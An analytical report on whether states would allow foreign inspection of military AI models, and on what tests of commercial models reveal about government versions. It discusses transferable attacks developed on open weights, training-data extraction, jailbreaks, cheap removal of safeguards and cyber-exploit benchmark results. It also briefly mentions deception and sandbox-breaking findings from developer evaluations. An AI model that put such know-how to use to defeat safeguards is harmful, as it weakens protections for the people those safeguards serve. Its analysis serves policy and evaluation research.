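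The Pentagon is now removing Claude from its systems. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, so other agencies can continue to use its models. The number and locations of Claude Gov copies still running are not public. Seventeen former national-security officials who filed a brief supporting Anthropic pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in Claude Mythos, a newer model with advanced cybersecurity abilities.

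### China's use of open models

China's armed forces don't publish strategies with delivery deadlines, so the evidence about their AI comes mostly from tenders, patents and research papers. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), have released the weights of many of their models, so a military unit can download one without signing a contract.

In 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen tenders from that year in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) indicated they would use DeepSeek's models, and one that referred to Qwen. It also reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks by itself. A US official had earlier told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the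 PLA and its suppliers, but Reuters could not verify the count.

This is good evidence that Chinese military buyers want these models, but weaker evidence that soldiers use them, because a tender records what a unit asked for and a patent can describe a machine that nobody has built. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found existed. Suppliers also had a commercial reason to mention DeepSeek in 2025, when the name was fashionable. On the public record, PLA use of DeepSeek is very likely, but its scale and operational importance are unknown.

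The tenders seldom show how much a model has been changed from the original. DeepSeek installed on a closed military network would belong on the first step of the scale. At least one research project went further. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, which they had made by fine-tuning Llama, an open model from the US company Meta, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service. ChatBIT was small even for its time, so it is weak evidence of what the PLA can do now, but it shows that a government's model can be built on one from a rival country's company. An agreement that gave US evaluators access only to Chinese commercial models would have missed ChatBIT's base model, although the evaluators could have downloaded Llama themselves.

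### France and Russia

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that publishes the weights of some of its models and sells others. The agreement gives the armed services, and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, access to Mistral's models and engineers. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the systems are to run on French infrastructure. French officials have said the arrangement protects sovereignty by keeping sensitive data under national control.

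A framework agreement sets the terms for a ministry's later orders. France's agreement shows that it intends to rely on a commercial developer, but not which models its forces have installed or whether anyone has trained them on defence data. The French systems could therefore belong on any of the first three steps.

Russia is the most interesting candidate for the fourth. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that more than 2,000 defence ministry staff had access to the ministry's "own" language model on a confidential network, citing an interview with a deputy defence minister in the newspaper *Kommersant*. Staff use it to search legislation and prepare summaries. The ministry plans to connect it to internal orders and manuals through a knowledge base, which would let the model draw on those documents without retraining.

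The model described as the ministry's own could be one that the ministry trained from scratch, fine-tuned from an open model or only installed on its own servers. The report does not identify the developer or the base model. Looking up regulations for 2,000 people does not require anything close to frontier ability, and there is no sign that this is a leading model.

### Weapons projects

Language models are only part of what governments hold. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a report on 14 October 2026 about weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten of those projects.

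Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said its requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's nonbinding principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

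Ten answers can't support an estimate for all 300 projects, and some came from projects at an early stage. A team that has identified a risk may be doing its job well, so the finding about risks is less alarming than it sounds. The answers about monitoring are more troubling because they suggest that some officials inside the programme could not have told a foreign inspector how the system would be monitored in use.

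An evaluator of commercial language models would probably learn little about many of these projects. A program that recognises vehicles in drone footage may use a small specialised model with no commercial equivalent, and a weapon can be dangerous even if it uses a model like this rather than a frontier model. Some military AI of this kind very likely belongs on the fourth step, because armed forces and their contractors have been training narrow models for years.

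### Has any state trained its own frontier model?

The table sorts the language models by the public evidence. Several of the entries are uncertain.

| System | Main public evidence | Likely place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The laboratory's announcement | Same weights on a closed network |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Official announcements of a "custom" version | Same weights or fewer safeguards |
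| Models under the May 2026 agreements | Signed agreements; extent of use unclear | Probably the first two steps |
| "OpenAI Mission Models" | A contract document that both parties disown | Fewer safeguards, if they exist |
| Claude Gov | Anthropic's announcement and court records | Fewer safeguards, probably with further training on undisclosed data |
| DeepSeek and Qwen in the PLA | Tenders, patents and papers | Same weights or further training |
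| ChatBIT | A research paper | Further training on military data |
| Mistral's models in the French forces | A framework agreement | Unknown, within the first three steps |
| The Russian ministry's "own" model | An official's statement | Unknown, possibly separate training |

The table lists no frontier model that a state trained separately. There is also some evidence that the United States doesn't have one. Mazol said that the department used to rely on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, and he described the move to commercial frontier models as an improvement. Los Alamos has one of the world's twenty fastest supercomputers, but it still got its reasoning model from OpenAI. The January memo sets out a plan to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in AI. In September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's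 chief digital and AI officer, said that the department didn't have enough computing capacity to run AI everywhere its suppliers were adding it. A department short of chips for running models would find it hard to spare tens of thousands of them to train one.

A secret programme could conceivably exist anyway. The classified annex could describe one, and a company could train a base model solely for the government under an undisclosed contract. But the large footprint of a new base model would be hard to hide from other companies and foreign intelligence services. The case against a secret programme is weaker for China, because the state has more control over what its companies and universities publish. The known tenders still suggest that China doesn't have one, since a military with a better model of its own would have less reason to ask for DeepSeek.

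A commercial model that a government has trained further on its own secrets would be much easier to hide than a separately trained frontier model, because the government could fine-tune it on a classified machine that already holds a copy of the weights. The supplier might not notice, and satellite images might not show it. The lack of public evidence is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that governments have secretly trained separate frontier models, but it is very weak evidence that they haven't fine-tuned commercial ones.

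## Why would a state refuse to show these systems?

Governments rarely explain why they keep a particular weapon or computer system secret, so outsiders have to infer their reasons for guarding military AI from general policy and the history of arms inspections. An important part of US policy changed in June 2026.

### US policy before and after June 2026

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) in October 2024. It counts a model's weights as "critical technical artifacts" because anyone who obtained them could recreate or use the model's abilities at a much lower cost. It also says that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI and repurpose it for their own national security.

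Even under Biden, NSM-25 assigned the US government's civilian testers only commercial models. The civilian AI Safety Institute led voluntary, unclassified tests of these models before their release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Department of Energy were to develop classified tests of how much the same models could help hackers or people trying to build nuclear weapons. If a security agency wanted a model for its own use, it did the evaluation itself, and the institute had no responsibility for it.

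President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), of 5 June 2026, rescinded and replaced NSM-25. The White House complained in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, that the older policy had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in actual policy. In the same piece, Nguyen, who used to work at the NSA, gives more weight to testing, pointing out that Biden's framework sent frontier models to a civilian standards body and pressed for shared international norms, whereas Trump's brings testing in-house.

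The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) contains several provisions that affect what a foreign evaluator could see. Agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI, but they may customise it or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. That permission covers both secret fine-tuning and separate training by the state. Agencies must also set up exchanges for sharing data and models across several closed networks. A model adapted by one agency could soon be running at five, so a treaty's list of versions and sites would quickly go out of date.

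Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a fielded AI system, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would rule out an agreement that let an international body switch off a military model, though it would not by itself prevent a foreign evaluator from asking a model questions or testing a spare copy.

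The memorandum also calls for advanced, high-security computing facilities and a test range for national-security AI. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, had until early October to submit standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels", which would be published only where appropriate. A classified annex was due a month before that, and the earlier NSM-25 had one too.

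The provision most likely to worry other governments is Trump's instruction to the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing information on threatening foreign AI, from chips and models to applications and policy. A Chinese official who read it would probably assume that any American evaluator of a Chinese model also worked for the intelligence agencies. American officials would presumably expect the same of Chinese evaluators.

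Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that extends some of this secrecy to commercial models. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, under rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure. The order rules out using this voluntary scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two June directives as a move towards a more custodial policy. Because of the secrecy, a foreign evaluator could test a product that anyone can buy and be unable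 to compare the results with the US government's.

None of these texts mentions foreign inspectors, but it is fairly safe to infer that the United States would refuse to show them its military and classified AI. A government that kept its own civilian testers out of such evaluations is unlikely to invite a rival's, and its reasons for refusing would probably resemble the ones below.

### What the model itself could give away

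Someone who holds a model's weights can practise attacks in private until one works, and that attack may then work on other models. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that attacks developed with full access to one model succeeded 70 to 77 per cent of the time against commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. Several of those commercial models were small and cheap. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports much less success against OpenAI's GPT-5, which is better defended. The earlier methods all failed, and the newest worked less than 19 per cent of the time.

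These results support keeping weights secret, but they also suggest that hiding only the government version may not protect much. If attacks transfer between models from different companies, they probably transfer more easily between a government version and the commercial model it came from. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* suggests that attacks transfer among open models partly because those models share training data and methods, and a fine-tuned model shares nearly everything with the original. The United States can already download DeepSeek's weights and look for weaknesses in them. If a Chinese military unit runs an unaltered copy, turning inspectors away hides almost nothing about the model, though it still hides how the unit uses it.

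Excluding only the classified copy of a proprietary model may not protect it. In the invented case of one company and four models, suppose an agreement excluded the classified copy but gave a rival full access to the trusted-customer version. The rival would learn the classified copy's weaknesses as well, because the two have identical weights. A government that took this danger seriously would also have to restrict deep access to some commercial models.

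Both studies measured whether a model would answer requests it should refuse. A rival army would more likely want to make a targeting model misread a photograph, or make an analyst's AI assistant treat a planted document as genuine, and it would first have to get that photograph or document onto a closed network. The studies are therefore indirect evidence of the military danger. They also concern attackers who have a copy of a model to practise on, so they are weaker evidence against giving access to an evaluator who can send only a limited number of questions under supervision.

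A model could also reveal what its owner trained it on. NSM-25 warned of "data spillage", in which a model exposes parts of its training data by accident or because someone has manipulated it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) provides good evidence that this can happen. Researchers obtained near-verbatim passages of books from commercial models, and they argue that long, distinctive passages are overwhelmingly likely to come from the training data because a model would almost never produce them by chance.

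Models do not memorise most of their training data, however. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that they memorise only portions of it. The rates can be very low. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested small models that fill in gaps in a text instead of writing it word by word. On one collection of documents, one of them exactly reproduced at most 0.41 per cent of the passages. Matches can also be false alarms. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a matching passage does not show memorisation unless the model is much more likely to produce it than to produce similar text from outside its training data.

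If an intelligence agency had fine-tuned a model on 100,000 secret passages, a rate of 0.41 per cent would expose about 410 of them, and one could be enough to identify an informant. But the researchers gave the model part of each passage and asked for the rest, and a foreign evaluator usually wouldn't have the first half of a secret report. The more realistic danger is probably that a spy service which already had part of a document could use the model to complete it or confirm that it was genuine.

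This reason for secrecy applies only to models trained on secrets. The copy of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos would contain no nuclear secrets unless the laboratory had fine-tuned it on them, and the laboratory could disconnect any store of secret documents before a test.

Test questions can reveal more than the answers. If a navy tests its model on the tides, harbour depths and radar coverage of one coast, anyone who reads the test will guess where the navy expects to fight. Tests for nuclear risks raise a similar problem, because under NSM-25 they could use classified data about weapons and threats. For tests of chemical and biological dangers, Biden's officials also wanted precautions so that nobody would mistake the tests for the development of offensive weapons. A foreign inspector who found a laboratory measuring how well an AI could plan a nerve-agent attack might well make that mistake.

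The host could avoid most of this by letting the evaluators bring their own questions. The host would then learn what the other government was worried about, though unusually good answers, such as fluent replies in the dialect of one border region, could still reveal something about the model's purpose. But concern about test tasks is mainly a reason to keep the tests secret, and it does not justify refusing all testing of the model.

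### What an inspection could reveal about the state

Some governments may want rivals to be unsure how good their AI is. A state that cannot tell whether another's cyber model could break into its command network may hesitate to start a crisis. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reject the usual historical example, that Saddam Hussein stayed vague about his weapons of mass destruction to frighten Iran. They cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this explanation and plenty against it.

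Ambiguity is also an unreliable deterrent, because the rival may guess too low. A better explanation for hiding strength is that disclosure would let the rival prepare for it. Coe and Vaynman mention earlier work showing that a state may conceal its strength for this reason even when doing so leads to war. This explanation fits some cyber abilities well. Once a government learns that a rival's model can find a certain flaw in its own software, it can repair the flaw, and the ability loses its value.

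States also have weaknesses to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because they were in poor condition. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 Admiralty assessment that some stocks of war material were at a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain wanted to hide it from France as well as from potential enemies. France was relying on a British guarantee against German attack, and inspections might have shown the French that the guarantee was worth little.

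A defence ministry could have weaknesses to hide, such as too few chips or systems that nobody monitors properly. The United States has already disclosed problems of both kinds, but an inspector could still learn more damaging details, such as which headquarters depends on which model and what happens when that model fails.

Sometimes the weakness a state wants to hide is only embarrassing. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals resisted missile inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power, and the leaders became more willing to accept inspectors. Foreign negotiators would find it hard to tell the two motives apart, and so might a president who relies on the generals for advice.

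Some of the secrets in these systems may also belong to companies or allies. A company that supplied a classified model would want to protect its weights and training methods from foreign competitors, and the White House already promised in its June order to protect developers' intellectual property when they give the US government itself early access. NSM-25 directed the Pentagon to study developing and sharing AI with selected allies. If a British agency had contributed data to an American model, the United States could hardly show the model to China without asking Britain.

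Governments can, however, ask suppliers and allies in advance to consent to inspection. A defence ministry could write the possibility of inspection into its contracts, though the supplier could charge more or insist on limits. Allies would probably be harder to persuade, because they would bear some of the risk and might gain nothing from the agreement.

### When inspections reveal too much

Most of these reasons describe the same conflict, in which the access that reassures one side can weaken the other. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of it. They start by asking why agreements to limit arms are rare, when arms are expensive and two rivals should usually both be better off with an agreement. They find the common explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors in.

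Their model has two states, a host that might arm and another that might monitor it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers to settle their dispute or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or building up its own forces. The host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept any offer. It can then secretly invest in arms, though the investment may fail. Opening up makes secret arming easier to detect, but it may also give the monitoring state an advantage in a conflict.

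A deal with inspections must make detection likely enough to deter the host from cheating (the *transparency requirement*). The inspections also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to abandon the deal and exploit what it has learned (the *security requirement*). If every inspection that would deter cheating also reveals too much to be safe, no deal is possible.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the host has promised not to build a certain kind of military AI. It would gain 6 points by cheating undetected, but lose 4 if inspectors caught it, because the other state would withdraw the benefits of the deal. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the average gain from cheating is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 points, so the host cheats. The gain falls to zero when the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent.

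The monitoring state gets 5 points from a deal that lasts. If it has only its own spies and satellites, which detect 20 per cent of cheating, it gets 2 points from abandoning the deal and exploiting what it has learned. Inspections raise the value of leaving by half a point for each ten percentage points of detection they add at a commercial site with few other secrets, and by a whole point at a military site.

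| Chance of detection | Host's average gain from cheating | Value of exploiting access to a commercial site | Value of exploiting access to a military site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | −2 | 5 | 8 |

At the commercial site, inspections work if their chance of detecting cheating is anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. In that range, the host has no incentive to cheat, and the other state gains no more from exploiting its access than the 5 points it gets from keeping the deal. At the military site, inspections good enough to deter cheating make exploitation worth 6 points, so the host expects the other state to exploit its access and refuses the inspections. The host would accept weaker inspections, but the other state has no reason to agree to them because they would leave the host tempted to cheat.

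The military deal could still be possible if the promise covered something less valuable. If undetected cheating gained the host only 4 points, a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough, and inspections at that level are only just safe. Better satellites would also help, because inspectors would be unnecessary if spies and satellites could detect 60 per cent of cheating on their own.

In the original model, unlike this example, the rounds repeat and the host can shut the inspectors out before it starts to arm. If inspections revealed only whether the host was cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting cheating was. The obstacle is that the monitoring state cannot credibly promise to ignore the other things its inspectors see.

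### How well the model fits AI

Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships but not aircraft. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the monitoring each limit required. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so spies and newspapers could detect violations. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so only intrusive inspections would have caught cheating, and those inspections would have exposed too much else.

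Training a new base model is hard to hide, but fine-tuning an existing one for military use is faster and easier to conceal. An agreement that tried to limit fine-tuning would need very intrusive inspections, many of them on networks full of unrelated secrets.

The conflict is also likely to be worse for some states than for others. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less harm to a state where a free press already reports on public affairs and private firms own the relevant sites than to one where the government controls information and the armed forces run the sites. By that reasoning, China would have more to lose than the United States from identical inspections, even if both governments were equally honest.

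An agreement can avoid this difficulty by covering only civilian systems. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because access to the bases would have given the United States useful information for choosing targets. They think critics who wanted perfect monitoring were comparing the deal with one Iran would never have accepted.

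Outsiders can badly misread a refusal, as they did with Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the offices of the security service that had concealed his weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same service protected him from assassination. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the visits, and senior US officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. A government's refusal to open a classified AI facility would likewise be poor evidence that it was breaking an agreement.

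Some of this history rests on private records, including British cabinet papers and captured tapes of Saddam's meetings. These records are good evidence that leaders really worried about what inspectors would see, but weaker evidence that the worry was decisive. Coe and Vaynman believe that without this worry Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is plausible but untestable, and Saddam also planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

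In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the same reasoning to a possible agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would declare its largest training runs and let the other monitor them. Data centres are fairly visible, which makes monitoring easier, but the same chips may serve a commercial product one day and an intelligence agency the next. A monitor who checked how a data centre used its chips could learn which sites do national-security work, where the bottlenecks are, and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

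Better technology may not solve this, because tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, as Vaynman warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Daley adds that a host has to consider what a rival might use future AI to infer from today's records. He expects a vicious circle, in which fear of espionage leads the host to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and politicians who distrust the agreement use those doubts to demand more access.

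In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, though this was not their only disagreement. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. Negotiators who left military AI out of a model access agreement would be making much the same choice.

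### When a state gains by showing something

Secrecy also has drawbacks, and states sometimes reveal military capabilities on purpose. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe a trade-off between showing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it will work in war. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could potentially duplicate that capability and when it doubts that the adversary could counter it.

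A government can reveal some AI abilities without losing the use of them. If it revealed one particular software flaw, it could no longer exploit that flaw once a rival repaired it. But showing that its model could find new flaws every week would give away very little, because the model could go on finding others. The demonstration might deter a rival more effectively than silence.

Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies several Cold War cases of deliberate disclosure, including the B-1 bomber and a series of missile-defence experiments. According to War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure*, the United States used this approach successfully against the Soviet Union when it revealed the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft. States make such disclosures partly to lead a rival to doubt its own weapons and waste money on the wrong ones. It is difficult to know how much the Soviet Union would have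 spent without these disclosures.

A state that puts on displays like these might still not welcome inspectors. A government that unveils a stealth aircraft chooses the day, the distance and the camera angle, but an inspector would choose what to examine. Coe and Vaynman leave out of their model the possibility that inspections could help the host in a conflict, reasoning that a state would already have revealed any information that worked in its favour. That seems reasonable for displays of strength.

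A government can invite journalists to watch a new weapon, but it has no equivalent way to show that it has not built one. If a rival wrongly believed that a state had trained a military model to attack its power grid, the rival might build a similar model or strike first. The accused state would then gain from letting a credible outsider look, even if that exposed some secrets. Iraq was in roughly that position before 2003, but Saddam Hussein considered openness too dangerous because he thought the inspections threatened his life and his rule.

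Daley thinks two AI powers could share an interest in early warning if both expected to keep developing AI, neither expected a small lead to last, and an emergency race to catch up would hurt them more than secrecy helped them. If a large lead brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country would have no incentive to take part. In NSPM-11, the White House promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Officials who believe such an advantage is achievable have little reason to let a rival monitor their progress, however safe the inspections are.

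## What does testing a commercial model show about the government's versions?

A government that keeps its own models secret may still let outsiders test commercial ones. Most of the advanced systems that governments are known to use began as commercial models, so these tests also provide some evidence about the secret systems. That evidence is much stronger when evaluators find a dangerous ability than when they find none.

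### From the commercial model to the government's copy

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a state has AI that can break into a company's network without human help, but is allowed to test only a commercial model from that state. The reasoning has four steps.

1. The evaluator asks where the government version came from. If it comes from the base model under test, the two share most of what training put into them.
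2. If the commercial model can break into the network, the state can probably use that ability too.
3. If the commercial model fails, the government version may still succeed. It may have fewer safeguards, further training, secret data, better tools or more computing power each time it runs.
4. If the state trained its own model from scratch, neither result reveals much.

Developers reason in the same way about their own products. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5. The company expected the public version, Fable 5, to behave similarly because the two share an underlying model.

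The second step has exceptions. The government may be running an older model than the one on sale, or a compressed one that fits on smaller machines. Fine-tuning a model for one job can also make it worse at another. But a state can usually also buy or download the commercial model, so it is safer to conclude that the state has access to the ability than that a particular classified copy has it.

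Tests of a commercial model also reveal more about what the government's version can do than about how it will behave. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the model handled harmful requests better because of safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's question. A defence ministry can write its own system prompt, so an evaluator who sees a commercial model decline to attack a computer outside its assignment has learned little about how the ministry's copy would behave. But if the commercial model carries out the attack, the ministry's copy can very likely do the same.

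### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising an estimate after new evidence. Call a test result clean if the evaluator found no dangerous capability. The rule is then:

*chance that the state has the capability, given a clean result = (prior chance that it has it × chance of a clean result if it has it) ÷ overall chance of a clean result*

The numbers that follow are invented. Before any test, the evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the government has the capability. Out of 1,000 governments in this position, 300 would have it and 700 would not.

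The evaluator first tests only the public version, with its filters on. Filters and other gaps often hide the capability, so 70 per cent of the 300 capable states, or 210, still produce a clean result. So do 95 per cent of the 700 states without the capability, or 665. The other 35 are either false alarms or cases in which the company has the capability but its government does not. Capable states therefore account for 210 of the 875 clean results, so a clean result lowers the estimated chance that a state has the capability from 30 per cent to 24.

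If the evaluator can instead test a closely related base model without safeguards, perhaps only 20 per cent of the capable states, or 60, produce a clean result. The estimate then falls to 60 out of 725, or about 8 per cent.

If the state trained its own model separately, a clean result is almost as likely when the state has the capability (94 per cent) as when it lacks it (95 per cent), so the estimate stays close to 30 per cent. It shifts a little because a country whose companies are good at AI is slightly more likely to have a good military model.

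| What the evaluator tests | Chance of a clean result if the state has the capability | Estimate after a clean result | Estimate after finding the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version with filters | 70% | 24% | 72% |
| Related base model without safeguards | 20% | 8% | 87% |
| Commercial model unrelated to the state's own | 94% | just under 30% | 34% |

If even the weak test of the public version finds something, the estimate rises from 30 to 72 per cent. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims as a general difficulty in verifying AI agreements, and the table shows how uneven it can be.

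Repeating a weak test adds almost nothing if the same filter blocks the same questions each time. In that case, the estimate should stay near 24 per cent after three clean results from the public version, and an evaluator who treated those results as independent would wrongly lower it to about 15 per cent.

The starting estimate also matters. A suspicious rival that began at 60 per cent would still be at 24 per cent after a clean result from the better test, the same estimate the first evaluator reached after the worse one. Two governments could read the same report and reasonably disagree about whether to worry.

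The estimates so far assume that the evaluator knows where the government version came from. Suppose instead there is a 20 per cent chance that the state secretly trained its own model. A clean result from the base model without safeguards then leaves the estimated chance that the government's model has the capability at about 14 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when the origin is known. Even a test that never missed a capability in a related model would leave the estimate at about 8 per cent, because it gives no information about an unrelated model. Past a certain point, evidence about a model's origin is therefore more useful than a better test.

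### What safeguards hide

Whether a real test comes closer to 70 or 20 per cent depends partly on what the safeguards hide. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are good evidence on this because they have identical weights. When Fable's filters block a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The filters blocked requests so consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests that Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, and the company did not report separate results for Fable.

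With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 did far better. ExploitBench, a public test, gives a model 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser and checks how many of 16 milestones it reaches on the way to a full attack. Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.6, or 79 per cent, when the test software prompted it to keep trying. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own version of the test on Opus 4.8 with its filters off and measured 38 per cent, according to the appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ. But an evaluator who tested Fable for hacking ability would in effect have measured Opus 4.8, and would have missed about half of what the weights could do.

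Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the next pair, released on 9 November 2026, as one underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, although Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If an evaluator gave both public versions the same questions, Fable 5.2 might therefore appear more capable partly because its filters blocked less.

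A test with "safeguards off" can also leave some safeguards on. CAISI, a civilian body in the Commerce Department and the successor to the AI Safety Institute, distinguishes *system-level* safeguards, such as filters around the model, from *model-level* ones, which are refusals trained into the weights. CAISI measured the abilities of US models with only the system-level safeguards off, so it tested no model without its trained refusals. A government version without those refusals could therefore do things that this kind of test would miss.

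How an evaluator asks can matter as much as which safeguards are on. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them. It then gave the model ten tasks that required building an attack on a known flaw step by step, and the model never refused, so an evaluator who used only the first set would have reported that the model was cautious.

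Jailbreaks are a poor substitute for access to a version without refusals. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. With GLM-5.2, that jailbreak tended to reduce the useful detail in answers about cyberattacks. An evaluator relying on those answers might therefore underestimate the model's capabilities.

### Further training and secret data

Further training can add new abilities as well as remove refusals. OpenAI studied both in 2025, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

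The resulting models still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights the company had not released. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. This suggests that the base model limits what further training can achieve, at least at the scale OpenAI tried, and that testing the base model is therefore useful. But the study covered only one family of models, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that it could release them safely. OpenAI also had no access to a government's secret data.

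A state can remove a model's safeguards at negligible cost. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An evaluator should therefore assume that a government version has only the safeguards its government wants, whatever the commercial version has.

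Hardly any public evidence shows how much secret data adds, but the effect could be large even if the weights stay the same. For example, an intelligence agency might keep a list of unrepaired flaws in a rival's power grid. An ordinary model that could search this list would be much more dangerous to the rival than the same model without it. The evaluator can't see the list, but could give the commercial model an invented one and measure how well the model uses it. This would give some idea of how much such a list could help, though it would not reveal what the agency knows.

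A state can also use a commercial model to build a separate system. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, trained a model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in the journal *Science* and outperformed it. A military laboratory could likewise use a commercial model to produce a small specialised system from the laboratory's own data. Tests of the commercial model might show that it is good at this kind of work, but not what the laboratory had built.

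### Tools, repeated attempts and low scores

A model's success at a task can vary between attempts, and a state may be able to make many more attempts than an evaluator. In July 2026, British and American testers gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models, which the testers ran with system-level safeguards off, reached step 28.5 on average.

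If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, an evaluator who ran the exercise once would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it fail, but a state that ran it twenty times would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, and a real network would be harder to attack. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, whereas the victim of a real attack might notice the first failed attempt and prevent further ones.

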